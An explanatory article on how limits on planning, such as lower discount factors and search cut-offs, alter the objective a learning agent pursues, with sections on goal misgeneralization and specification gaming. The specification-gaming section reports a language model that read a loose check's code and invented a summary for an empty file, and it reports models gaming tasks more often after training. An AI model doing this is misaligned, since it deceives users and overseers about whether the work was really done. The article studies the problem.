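# How limits on planning can change the objective a learned agent pursues

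## What is a limit on planning, and what is an agent's objective?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by working out what is likely to follow from it. A chess program plans when it searches through moves and replies, but a thermostat does not plan. Designers of learning agents often limit planning. They may count only outcomes in the near future, stop a search after a few steps, or penalize the agent for using computation. They do this to save computer time, to keep the agent from relying on a faulty picture of the world, or in the hope that a short-sighted agent will be safer. Such a limit can change the objective the agent in effect pursues, as well as how well the agent performs.

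### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The designer defines the reward, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy that collects a lot of it.

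Suppose a coin-collecting robot starts at a door, where there is one coin. It can take the coin, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, or walk into an empty corridor for a reward of 0. From the corridor it can walk into a vault, also for 0, where taking the three coins inside earns 3 and ends the run. It can also quit with nothing in the corridor or the vault. The only real decision is whether to take one coin now or three coins two steps later.

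Which is better depends on how the designer weighs delay. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. The return is the sum of all rewards weighted in this way:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking to the vault yields 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, against 1 for the coin at the door. The discount factor also sets the planning horizon, which is how far into the future consequences count. This horizon has no sharp cutoff, because discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

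A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. For the best policy, the values obey the Bellman equation, which ties the value of acting now to the values available one step later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the max picks the best action a′ in each. Nothing is random in the robot's building, so the sum has a single term, and we can solve the equation backwards from the vault. The vault is worth 3, and the corridor is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Walking on from the door is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, so the best policy leaves the single coin where it is. The equation breaks a problem about the entire future into many one-step problems,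 and several of the limits below amount to changing one of its terms.

### Regularisation

Real agents seldom know the transition probabilities T. They estimate them from experience, and the estimates contain errors. Designers can limit the effect of these errors with regularisation, a constraint or penalty added to learning, usually to stop the learner from fitting noise. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, accuracy on fresh data rises, levels off and then falls as the program is allowed more complicated hypotheses, because it begins to fit accidents of the sample. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters in a neural network, is a common remedy. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to planning in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that fully trusts its estimated model may choose a plan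 that looks excellent only because the model is wrong somewhere. They call this planner overfitting, and they guard against it by restricting the plans that the agent considers.

### Ways to limit planning

The most common limit is a lower discount factor. The designer still evaluates the agent with γ but has it plan with a smaller planning discount factor, γₚ, which changes only one symbol in the Bellman equation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, describe shortened horizons as common practice for speeding up computation, and show that they can also produce better policies when the agent has estimated its model from data. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, point to uses in mobile health, medicine and education. They also recall a classic interpretation, that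 planning with γₚ is like planning for a run that might end at every step with probability 1 − γₚ. With γₚ set to 0.5, the coin robot plans as if it had a one-in-four chance of lasting the two steps to the vault. The vault's reward of 3 is then worth only 0.75 in its plan, less than the 1 it gets for the coin at the door, so it takes the coin. At γₚ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A cut-off on search depth leaves the reward and the discount factor alone and acts on the search. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define a planner of depth d by applying the Bellman equation d times, starting from zero:

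Q_d(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

T̂ is the agent's estimate of the transition probabilities, and d is the planning depth. Rewards that take more than d steps to obtain contribute nothing, whereas discounting reduces a reward's value gradually with each extra step. With d = 2, the coin robot's search from the door stops before it picks up the three coins, so walking on scores 0 and the robot takes the single coin. With d = 3, walking on scores the full 2.43.

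Noise assumed during planning acts on what the planner expects of the agent's own later conduct. Arumugam and colleagues have the planner suppose that at each future step the agent will, with probability ε, pick an action at random. In the Bellman equation they replace the max by a mixture of the best action's value and the average over all actions. Long plans suffer most, because more steps have to go right. The coin robot has two actions in the corridor and two in the vault, so with ε = 0.8 its planner expects the right choice only 60% of the time in each place, and walking on drops to 2.43 × 0.36, or about 0.87. The robot takes the coin at the door again. (An ε of 0.8 is extreme. The example needs it because the detour is so short.)

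A penalty on computation discourages the program that makes the choices from running for long before it answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a penalty on the running time of a trained network. Some networks might search over possible actions, which makes them learned planners, and a time penalty would favour networks that rely on rules of thumb worked out during training. A designer who sets a search depth knows exactly what the planner loses, but under a time penalty, training determines how the network reduces its computation.

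Another limit is myopic training, which reinforces each action only according to its immediate or near-term reward. This limit applies to the feedback, and the agent may contain no explicit planner with a horizon to shorten. Short-sighted feedback may or may not produce a short-sighted agent.

Designers often penalise an agent for straying from a reference policy. This is also called regularisation, but it limits the agent's behaviour and leaves its lookahead unchanged. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the penalty adds up, over the states that the agent visits, how far its action probabilities diverge from those of a base policy. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes the related trust-region method, which penalises abrupt changes between one version of the policy and the next. If the coin robot usually walks to the vault under the reference policy, a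 penalty for straying from that policy pushes the robot towards the longer plan.

### Three things that "the objective changed" can mean

In most reinforcement learning research, the designer gives the agent the same reward used to judge it. Sorg and colleagues distinguish the designer's objective, which is the reward and time weighting the designer uses to judge the agent, from the internal reward, which the agent plans to maximise. Because these can differ, the claim that a limit on planning "changed the objective" is ambiguous, and the arguments in this field are hard to follow without distinguishing its meanings.

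A limit on planning can change the quantity the agent maximises, as lowering the discount factor does explicitly. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) acknowledges this effect in its own method, which trains the agent on a shortened horizon and uses a heuristic, a rough prior guess at long-term value, to estimate the value beyond that horizon. The shortened problem takes fewer samples to solve, but it gives the agent an incentive to do well by the heuristic instead of by the original long-term return. The method lengthens the horizon again as experience accumulates, so the distortion is meant to be temporary. The agent may solve the shortened problem perfectly, so the changed objective does not imply a lack of competence.

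It can also mean that the agent has the same goal but pursues it badly. Sorg and colleagues built a simulated bird that lives on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors and earns a reward of 1 for each worm it eats. From the worst position, the bird must look eight steps ahead to find a worm. A bird that searches less deeply finds no worm on any branch from some squares, so it rates every action at zero and picks one at random. Its reward still comes only from worms, and it wanders only because its search is too short.

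A changed objective can also mean that training has given the agent a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where collecting an apple earns +1 and colliding with a monster earns -1. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster that runs into it. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, so gathering shields was a sound policy. In 200-step test episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 200-step episodes did this less, and one trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. The reward was correct throughout, and the short episodes had their effect by narrowing what the agent encountered in training, without changing the weight of delayed reward.

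From outside, the three can look identical. Picture three coin robots, all standing at the door, all taking the single coin:

- The discounting robot searches as deeply as it likes but plans with γₚ = 0.5, so the vault is worth 0.75 to it.
- The shallow robot has the designer's rewards and the designer's γ of 0.9, and a search that stops at depth 2.
- The nearest-coin robot learned in buildings where the vault was always empty. Heading for the nearest coin was the best policy there, and that is the goal it acquired.

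If every robot searches more deeply, the shallow robot walks to the vault, but the other two still take the coin at the door. If every discount factor is set to 0.9 instead, only the discounting robot walks to the vault. Neither change alters what the nearest-coin robot does, and better planning would only help it reach the wrong coin more efficiently.

Whether an agent is pursuing a different objective or pursuing the designer's objective badly depends partly on how we describe it. A search of depth 2 exactly maximises the discounted sum of the first two rewards, which could be called a different objective. It is more useful to say that the agent is pursuing the designer's objective badly when it still has the designer's reward and time weighting, and more computation alone would correct its behaviour.

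Someone who sees only an agent's behaviour can still describe it by an effective objective, which is a reward and time weighting that would produce the same behaviour in an agent that planned without limits. Usually more than one effective objective fits. If a robot takes the coin at the door, its choice fits the true coin values with any discount factor below about 0.58, and it also fits a discount factor of 0.9 with a vault worth less than about 1.23. Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve and the objective that a learned planner uses in its search. They say that even a bottle cap arguably has an objective of the first kind, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

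### Proxy objectives and specification gaming

The nearest-coin robot acquired a proxy objective, a goal that correlates with the designer's objective in training but differs from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before. Moving right had earned full reward throughout training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

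*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formal account of why such proxies survive. If the situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare in training, a policy that pursues the proxy loses very little average reward, and a method that maximises average reward does little to select against it. Saying that the agent "has" the proxy goal is slightly loose. Shah and colleagues, for instance, require only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the network represent that goal internally.

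*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming, also called reward hacking, if it scores highly on the evaluation function and the developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's set-ups, a language model has to work through a list of tasks and save its answers. One task is to summarise an article, but the file for that task is empty. The prompt tells the model that a loose check will look only for an answer to every task in the right basic format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the check's code, and made up a summary.

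*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into those where the reward is flawed and those where the environment has bugs or gaps the agent can use, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The invented summary is a case of flawed reward, because the check rewarded format but not content.

A proxy objective is a goal that the agent has, while specification gaming is behaviour that exploits a stated reward. The score distinguishes the two examples, because the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin scored badly on a correct reward, whereas the invented summary in the data-entry task passed a faulty check. To fix these problems, one would vary the training levels in CoinRun and rewrite the check in the data-entry task. The two can also occur together. A model rewarded for passing loose checks in training might acquire passing checks as a goal, and then look for loose checks elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian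 and colleagues found that models gamed their tasks more often after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including on tasks unlike those in training. This is consistent with the models having acquired such a goal, but they could also have become better at spotting and using loopholes without any new goal.

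## How does a shorter horizon change what an agent prefers?

Suppose that an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 3γ⁵, which is greater than 1 only if γ is above about 0.80. A designer who judges the agent with γ = 0.95 values the later reward at 2.32 and wants the agent to wait. If the agent plans with γₚ = 0.7, the later reward is worth only 0.50 to it, so it takes the 1. A deeper search would not alter this choice, because the lower discount factor has changed the quantity the agent maximises.

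A hard cut-off can lead to the same choice. A planner that counts rewards only up to four steps away ignores a reward at step five, however large it is, whereas the agent with γₚ = 0.7 would wait for anything above about 6. If the planner stops early only to save computation, it is pursuing the designer's objective badly, and searching one more step would correct its choice.

### The effective horizon

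Researchers often summarise a discount factor γ by its effective horizon, usually taken to be 1/(1 − γ) steps. This gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the same total as that many steps at full weight. If γ is read, as earlier, as the chance of surviving each step, the effective horizon is also the average length of a run. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on this reading.

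Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this number the quasi-horizon and compares it with a stricter measure, the delay beyond which half of the total weight remains. That delay is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95, the quasi-horizon is 20 steps and the stricter measure is about 13.5. Hutter says such an agent will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb, because an agent may wait for a reward beyond it if the reward is large enough. In the example above, the threshold of 0.80 corresponds to an effective horizon of about five steps, which matches the five-step wait only by coincidence. If the later reward is 30 instead of 3, the threshold drops to about 0.51, where the effective horizon is only two steps, and the agent still waits five steps for the reward.

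### Why a policy can stay the same and then switch

As the discount factor γ falls from 0.99 to 0.81, the value of the later reward falls smoothly from 2.85 to 1.05, but the agent still waits for it. The agent switches to the immediate reward of 1 only when the later reward is worth less than that, as it is at γ = 0.80, where its value is 0.98.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why this happens in general. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Between those points, the same policy has the higher value. Since there are finitely many policies, the range of discount factors splits into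 finitely many segments, each with its own best policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes.

The switch can be costly. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, gave an agent a choice between a reward of 4 at any step and a reward of 1,000 for choosing the other action six times in a row. The agent already knew how its environment worked, so errors in learning played no part. They raised γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1:

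- At every value up to 0.4, the agent followed the same short-sighted policy and collected 792 in 200 steps.
- At 0.5 it wavered between the two policies, probably because their values were close and its search was approximate.
- At every value from 0.6 upwards it collected 33,000.

A designer who lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.6 would have seen no change in the total and might have concluded that lowering it further was safe.

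In practice, designers often choose the discount factor γ to keep learning stable. Tessler and Mannor (2020) argue in *Reward Tweaking* that this changes the task. They built a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, except that a step in a puddle on the way gives −0.5. Going to the goal yields the highest total reward, −6.5. When γ is below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle and ends with −11. The smaller penalties come immediately, and the agent gives too little weight to the later penalties it could avoid by reaching the goal.

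Lowering the discount factor γ does not always move an agent steadily away from far-sighted behaviour. In a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives an immediate reward of 1. The other gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 over three successive steps, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The two actions are equally good at γ = 1/4 and at γ = 1/2. Above 1/2, the agent takes the immediate 1 because the later loss of 8 counts heavily enough to make the second action worse. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the loss is discounted enough that the agent prefers the second action. Below 1/4, the 6 is also discounted so much that the agent takes the immediate 1 again. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the best policy can alternate between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Testing an agent at two discount factors therefore does not show what it will do at those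 in between.

For any task, a high enough discount factor γ below 1 guarantees the far-sighted policy, meaning one that remains best for every γ closer to 1. The γ required can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions in which the necessary effective horizon grows like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so it roughly doubles with every three extra states. These cases were designed to be hard and are not typical tasks, but they show that no single γ below 1 is safe for all tasks.

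Even above the threshold, discounting breaks ties in favour of earlier rewards. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used this effect to train language models to solve mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the chance of a correct answer and, among equally accurate policies, minimises the length of successful reasoning. On a set of grade-school problems, the model Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct used 22% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy stayed at 91%. They had chosen the setting that gave the shortest answers while preserving accuracy in training, so the result shows that a harmless range of γ existed for this model, but a designer would still have to find it.

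With a lower γ, the agent trades accuracy for speed. Suppose a quick answer is right 80% of the time, and a careful answer is always right but takes 100 more tokens. The agent prefers the careful answer only if γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.998. Ayoub and colleagues saw this trade-off in a smaller model, where lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. The agent again maximises a changed quantity, since the designer cared mainly about correct answers but the training reward heavily penalised length.

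### Preferences that change as time passes

An agent that discounts rewards by a constant factor γ per step may be very short-sighted, but its preferences between futures don't change over time unless it learns something new. The preferences of a planner with a cut-off may change even without new information, so a cut-off differs in kind from a low discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe both with a discount function d(t), the weight that an agent gives to a reward t steps away:

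- Exponential discounting is d(t) = γᵗ, the usual kind.
- Hyperbolic discounting is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.
- Bounded planning is d(t) = 1 up to step n, and 0 after it.

Here t starts at 0, so a cut-off at n corresponds to a planning depth of n + 1.

A discount function d is temporally consistent if delaying two sequences of rewards by the same amount never changes which one the agent prefers. Only exponential discounting has this property, a result credited to Strotz (1955) and to Lattimore and Hutter. To see why, suppose an agent must choose between a reward a at delay t and a reward b one step later. It prefers b if d(t + 1)/d(t) is greater than a/b. As time passes, t falls, so if the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) varies with t, the preference flips for some a and b. Preventing this requires a constant ratio, which gives d(t) = γᵗ.

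Hyperbolic discounting is well known from research on people and animals. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but if the dates were 365 and 366 days away, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and time in days produces both choices. Today, the $1.1 million offered for tomorrow is worth only $0.55 million. With the later dates, the larger sum is worth 1.1/367 million dollars, slightly more than the 1/366 million for the smaller one. An exponential discounter would make the same choice in both cases.

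This pattern can arise for a sensible reason. Fedus and colleagues describe Sozou's (1998) result that an agent can have exactly hyperbolic weights if it does not know how likely it is to be cut off at each step. This happens when it averages over the possible risks, with suitable starting beliefs. If the agent also updated those beliefs as it survived, it would rescale all its remaining weights by the same factor, and its ranking would not change. The reversals appear when the agent returns to its starting beliefs each time it plans.

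The gym example from Skalse and Abate shows what a reversal does to behaviour. An agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home for 0. Once it has the membership, it can exercise, for −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for 30, or it can go home for 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying and exercising is worth

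−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and now going home is better.

The agent's behavior depends on how it deals with the conflict. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A naïve agent replans at each step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way, and none would buy a membership and then not use it.

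The hyperbolic agent maximises a different quantity from the exponentially discounted reward by which a designer might judge it. More computation would not help the naïve agent, because it already finds the best plan by its own weights at each step. The problem is that the weight it gives a particular date changes as that date approaches.

### What happens when a planner with a cut-off replans

In another illustrative case, the planner has a cut-off and looks only two steps ahead. A path gives a reward of 2 at step 1 and a penalty of 10 at step 3. The agent gets 0 if it stays off the path, or if it enters and turns back at step 1 before collecting the reward. Once it collects the reward, it can no longer leave the path.

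| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the path | 0 | +2 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| What the planner counts at step 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | out of view | +2 |
| What the planner counts at step 1 | past | +2 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

At step 0 the planner values the path at +2 and enters. One step later it values the rest of the path at −8 and turns back, though it has received no reward and observed nothing unexpected. If turning back carried a penalty, the agent would incur it and gain nothing. If turning back were impossible, the agent would end up with a net loss of 8. An exponential discounter would compare 2γ with 10γ³ at the start and 2 with 10γ² one step later. Dividing the first pair by γ gives the second, so its preference would not change.

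A depth-limited agent that replans may therefore have no single fixed ranking of whole futures. At step 0 it ranks the path above staying out, and at step 1 it ranks turning back above the same path. If computation is the only limit, the agent is still pursuing the designer's objective, but badly, since a planner that looked three steps ahead would stay off the path. If the designer has written the cut-off into the objective as the agent's weighting of time, the agent maximises a changed quantity, which differs at each step because the planning window moves with the agent. Training has not given the agent a new goal in either case, though an observer who saw it enter the path and turn back might well suspect that it had.

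An agent can also seem impatient solely because it has poor foresight. In the economic model of *Myopia and Discounting*, agents systematically reverse their preferences because they forecast the future imperfectly. Someone with a self-control problem might want to bind themselves to a plan, but these agents do not. They also discount less when they have more relevant experience or think longer about the choice, which would not happen if they had a fixed taste for early rewards.

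In the worst case, a moving cut-off leads an agent to put off its reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment in which stopping gives a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next always sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it keeps planning to stop at the next step and never receives anything. An exponential discounter stops once the improvement is too small to justify the delay, which happens at the third step if γ = 0.9.

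The inconsistency arises because the cut-off moves. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent which counts every reward up to a fixed date, and none after it, is consistent, because the weight of each date stays the same as the agent approaches it. This does not contradict the result about exponential discounting, because discount functions that depend only on delay cannot express a fixed date. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in exponential weights, can reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

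Programs that play games such as chess commonly search to a fixed depth and replan after every move, so they have this kind of moving cut-off. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. The programs also usually add a rough score for the position where the search stops, as Hutter notes, so what lies beyond the cut-off still has some influence on the move.

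## Why can planning less produce better results?

An agent that has only estimated how its environment works can score higher on the designer's own measure by planning less, because errors in the estimate affect long plans more. This can happen even though lowering the discount factor makes the agent maximise a different quantity from the one the designer measures. If the agent knows exactly how its environment works, planning less can't improve its score.

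Suppose that twenty corridors lead off from the coin robot's door, each with a vault of three coins two steps away. Each vault is open on only 20% of visits. With γ = 0.9, a corridor is worth 0.81 × 3 × 0.2, or about 0.49, so the robot should take the single coin at the door. But the robot doesn't know the 20% figure. It has tried each corridor five times and treats the success rate it saw as the true one. If a vault was open three times out of five, its corridor seems worth 0.81 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.46, which is more than the coin. Any one corridor has about a 6% chance of a record at least that good, but the chance that at least one of the twenty has it is about 70%. The robot goes wherever the record is best, so it will probably give up a sure coin for a vault that happened to be open on most of its visits.

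This is planner overfitting, and a lower planning discount factor reduces it. With γₚ = 0.7, the robot prefers a vault to the coin only if the vault was open at least four times out of five, and the chance that any of the twenty vaults has such a record is about 13%. The robot would still walk to a vault that was open every time, which it values at 1.47. With γₚ = 0.5, it takes the coin whatever the vaults' records, so it would also ignore a vault that really was always open. More data reduces the overfitting by making the robot's estimates more accurate. After 50 tries per corridor, a robot planning with the full γ of 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of wrongly choosing a vault over the coin.

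### The discount factor as a limit on complexity

Jiang and colleagues formalized this intuition by comparing planning with supervised learning. A supervised learner overfits when it has too many hypotheses to choose from. Similarly, a planner that treats its estimated model as true can overfit when too many policies could turn out to be optimal. Jiang and colleagues showed that the discount factor controls how many policies could be optimal.

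The count includes every policy that is optimal for some choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γₚ = 0, the count is one (if there are no ties), because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. At a high enough γₚ, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

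For almost any policy, the proof of this lower bound constructs a world where following the policy leads to the state with the highest reward and any deviation leads to a worse state. The agent stays forever in whichever of the two it reaches. If the agent gives future rewards enough weight, the policy is optimal whatever the immediate rewards along the way. The construction fixes the action only in those two final states, so the exponent is |S| − 2.

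Raising γₚ never removes a policy from the count. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a world in which a policy is optimal at the lower discount factor and slow that world down, so that on some steps the agent stays where it is. The same policy is optimal in the slowed world at the higher discount factor. For example, if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99, the agent in the slowed world stays where it is on 10 steps out of 11 on average. Every policy is then worth exactly ten times as much as in the original world at 0.9, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

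The theory leaves open whether the count grows gradually or jumps at some value of γₚ. Arumugam and colleagues estimated the count by generating random transition probabilities for environments with ten states and two actions. Their fitted curve rises smoothly from 1 policy at γₚ = 0 to about 20 at γₚ = 0.99. This is far below 256 because the larger figure also counts odd policies that are optimal in environments built specially to make them so.

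### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues then bound the planning loss. This is the difference between what the best policy would earn and what the agent's policy earns, both judged in the true environment with the designer's γ, from whichever starting state makes the difference largest. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, which are never negative, and has n observations of what follows each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

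(γ − γₚ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γₚ)] × Rmax + 2Rmax / (1 − γₚ)² × √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward and |Π| is the count of possibly optimal policies at γₚ.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. A reward t steps away loses γᵗ − γₚᵗ of its weight, and summing these losses over all future steps gives the fraction in front of Rmax. The term is zero when γₚ equals γ and grows as γₚ falls.

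The second term is the loss caused by errors in the model, and it shrinks as n grows. It also shrinks as γₚ falls. Errors build up over fewer steps, which lowers the factor 1/(1 − γₚ)², and there are fewer policies whose value the model might overestimate, which lowers |Π|. Since the two terms move in opposite directions as γₚ changes, their total can be smallest at a value of γₚ between 0 and γ. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't assume known rewards and replaces the count of policies with a measure of how easily their values can fit random noise.

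The bound explains why there is a trade-off, but it is too pessimistic for a designer to use to choose a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, lowering γₚ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 Rmax, although no policy can earn more than 100 Rmax in total. The same change lowers the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 Rmax to 200 Rmax. Arumugam and colleagues calculated the bound for their random environments and found that it is lowest at γₚ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 observations of each action in each state, and at γₚ = γ with more than 900,000. It is lowest at an intermediate value only between those figures.

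*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) ties the loss more closely to the structure of the environment. Its bound depends on how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and on how much the states differ in value. If actions have no effect on the next state, a short horizon causes no loss, because the best the agent can do is take the largest immediate reward. The bound is tighter than Jiang and colleagues' bound when the estimated model is accurate enough, but calculating it requires the true model, which the agent doesn't have.

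### Experiments with shorter horizons and other limits

In practice, the benefit of planning less appears with far less data than the bound suggests. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and set the designer's γ to 0.99. The agent estimated each environment from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random steps, then planned with values of γₚ from 0 to 0.99. As γₚ increased, the loss typically fell and then rose again. The best γₚ increased with the amount of data in almost all the environments, but it averaged less than about 0.65 even with 50 runs. In a related test, raising γₚ kept improving the policy's value in the estimated model, but its value in the true environment improved and then worsened, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

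Limiting search depth can help in the same way. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator on a benchmark called RockSample. The planner had no model errors to exploit, but it could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, so its estimates of what lay ahead were noisy. An intermediate depth earned the most reward in every case, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Extra computation would therefore help this agent only if enough of it went into sampling more futures rather than searching deeper.

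Arumugam and colleagues compared three limits: a lower discount factor, random actions assumed during planning, and a smaller policy network. All three gave U-shaped curves. The curves for random actions were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor, with the best amount of randomness falling as data increased. The researchers suggest that assuming random actions may also effectively shorten the planning horizon, because a long chain of random actions makes distant states harder to predict and so reduces their weight.

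The test of smaller networks used Lunar Lander, a game in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently in a target area. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model of the spacecraft's motion on 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, then trained policies entirely inside that model. They varied the size of the policy network from 1 hidden unit to 2,000. Larger networks scored higher in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual game.

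Using a smaller network does not change the reward or the discount factor. Planner overfitting can therefore occur without any change in horizon, and designers can reduce it without changing the quantity that the agent maximises. Arumugam and colleagues prove a general result that covers all three limits. If the planner chooses only from a restricted set of policies, its loss is at most the gap in value between the best policy overall and the best in the set, plus twice the model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the set. As policies are added to the set, the gap shrinks or stays the same, while the largest error grows or stays the same. Lowering the discount factor is one convenient way to restrict the set.

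An agent that can't see the full state of its environment may need an even shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the lower the discount factor needed for the far-sighted policy tended to be. When all the states looked the same, the agent lost nothing by planning with γₚ = 0. Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The longest horizon did best when the sensors were clean, but a shorter one could do better when they were slightly noisy. No agent learned the task when the sensors were very noisy.

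The right amount of planning therefore depends on data that the designer may not have when setting up the agent. Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γₚ by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned in a model built from two, and judged the policy with the designer's γ in a model built from the third. No fixed value of γₚ was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value for each amount. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method can be biased when data are scarce, because a model built from a few observations contains less randomness than the real environment, and a short-sighted policy may look good in it.

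### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Many agents learn values directly from experience, without a model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) of a state's value each time it visits the state, moving it towards the reward r it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. The size of each adjustment is

α[r + γₚV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the learning rate. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering the discount factor here is the same as keeping the original one and adding a penalty. If we take out a factor of γₚ/γ, the adjustment becomes

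α(γₚ/γ) × [(γ/γₚ)r + γV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ − γₚ)/γₚ)V(s)]

The designer's γ now multiplies V(s′), and the final term pulls V(s) towards zero, just as a penalty of λV(s)² would with λ = (γ − γₚ)/(2γₚ). For γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. Adding the penalty alone would not give exactly the same result, because the equivalence also requires a learning rate about 9% lower and rewards 10% larger.

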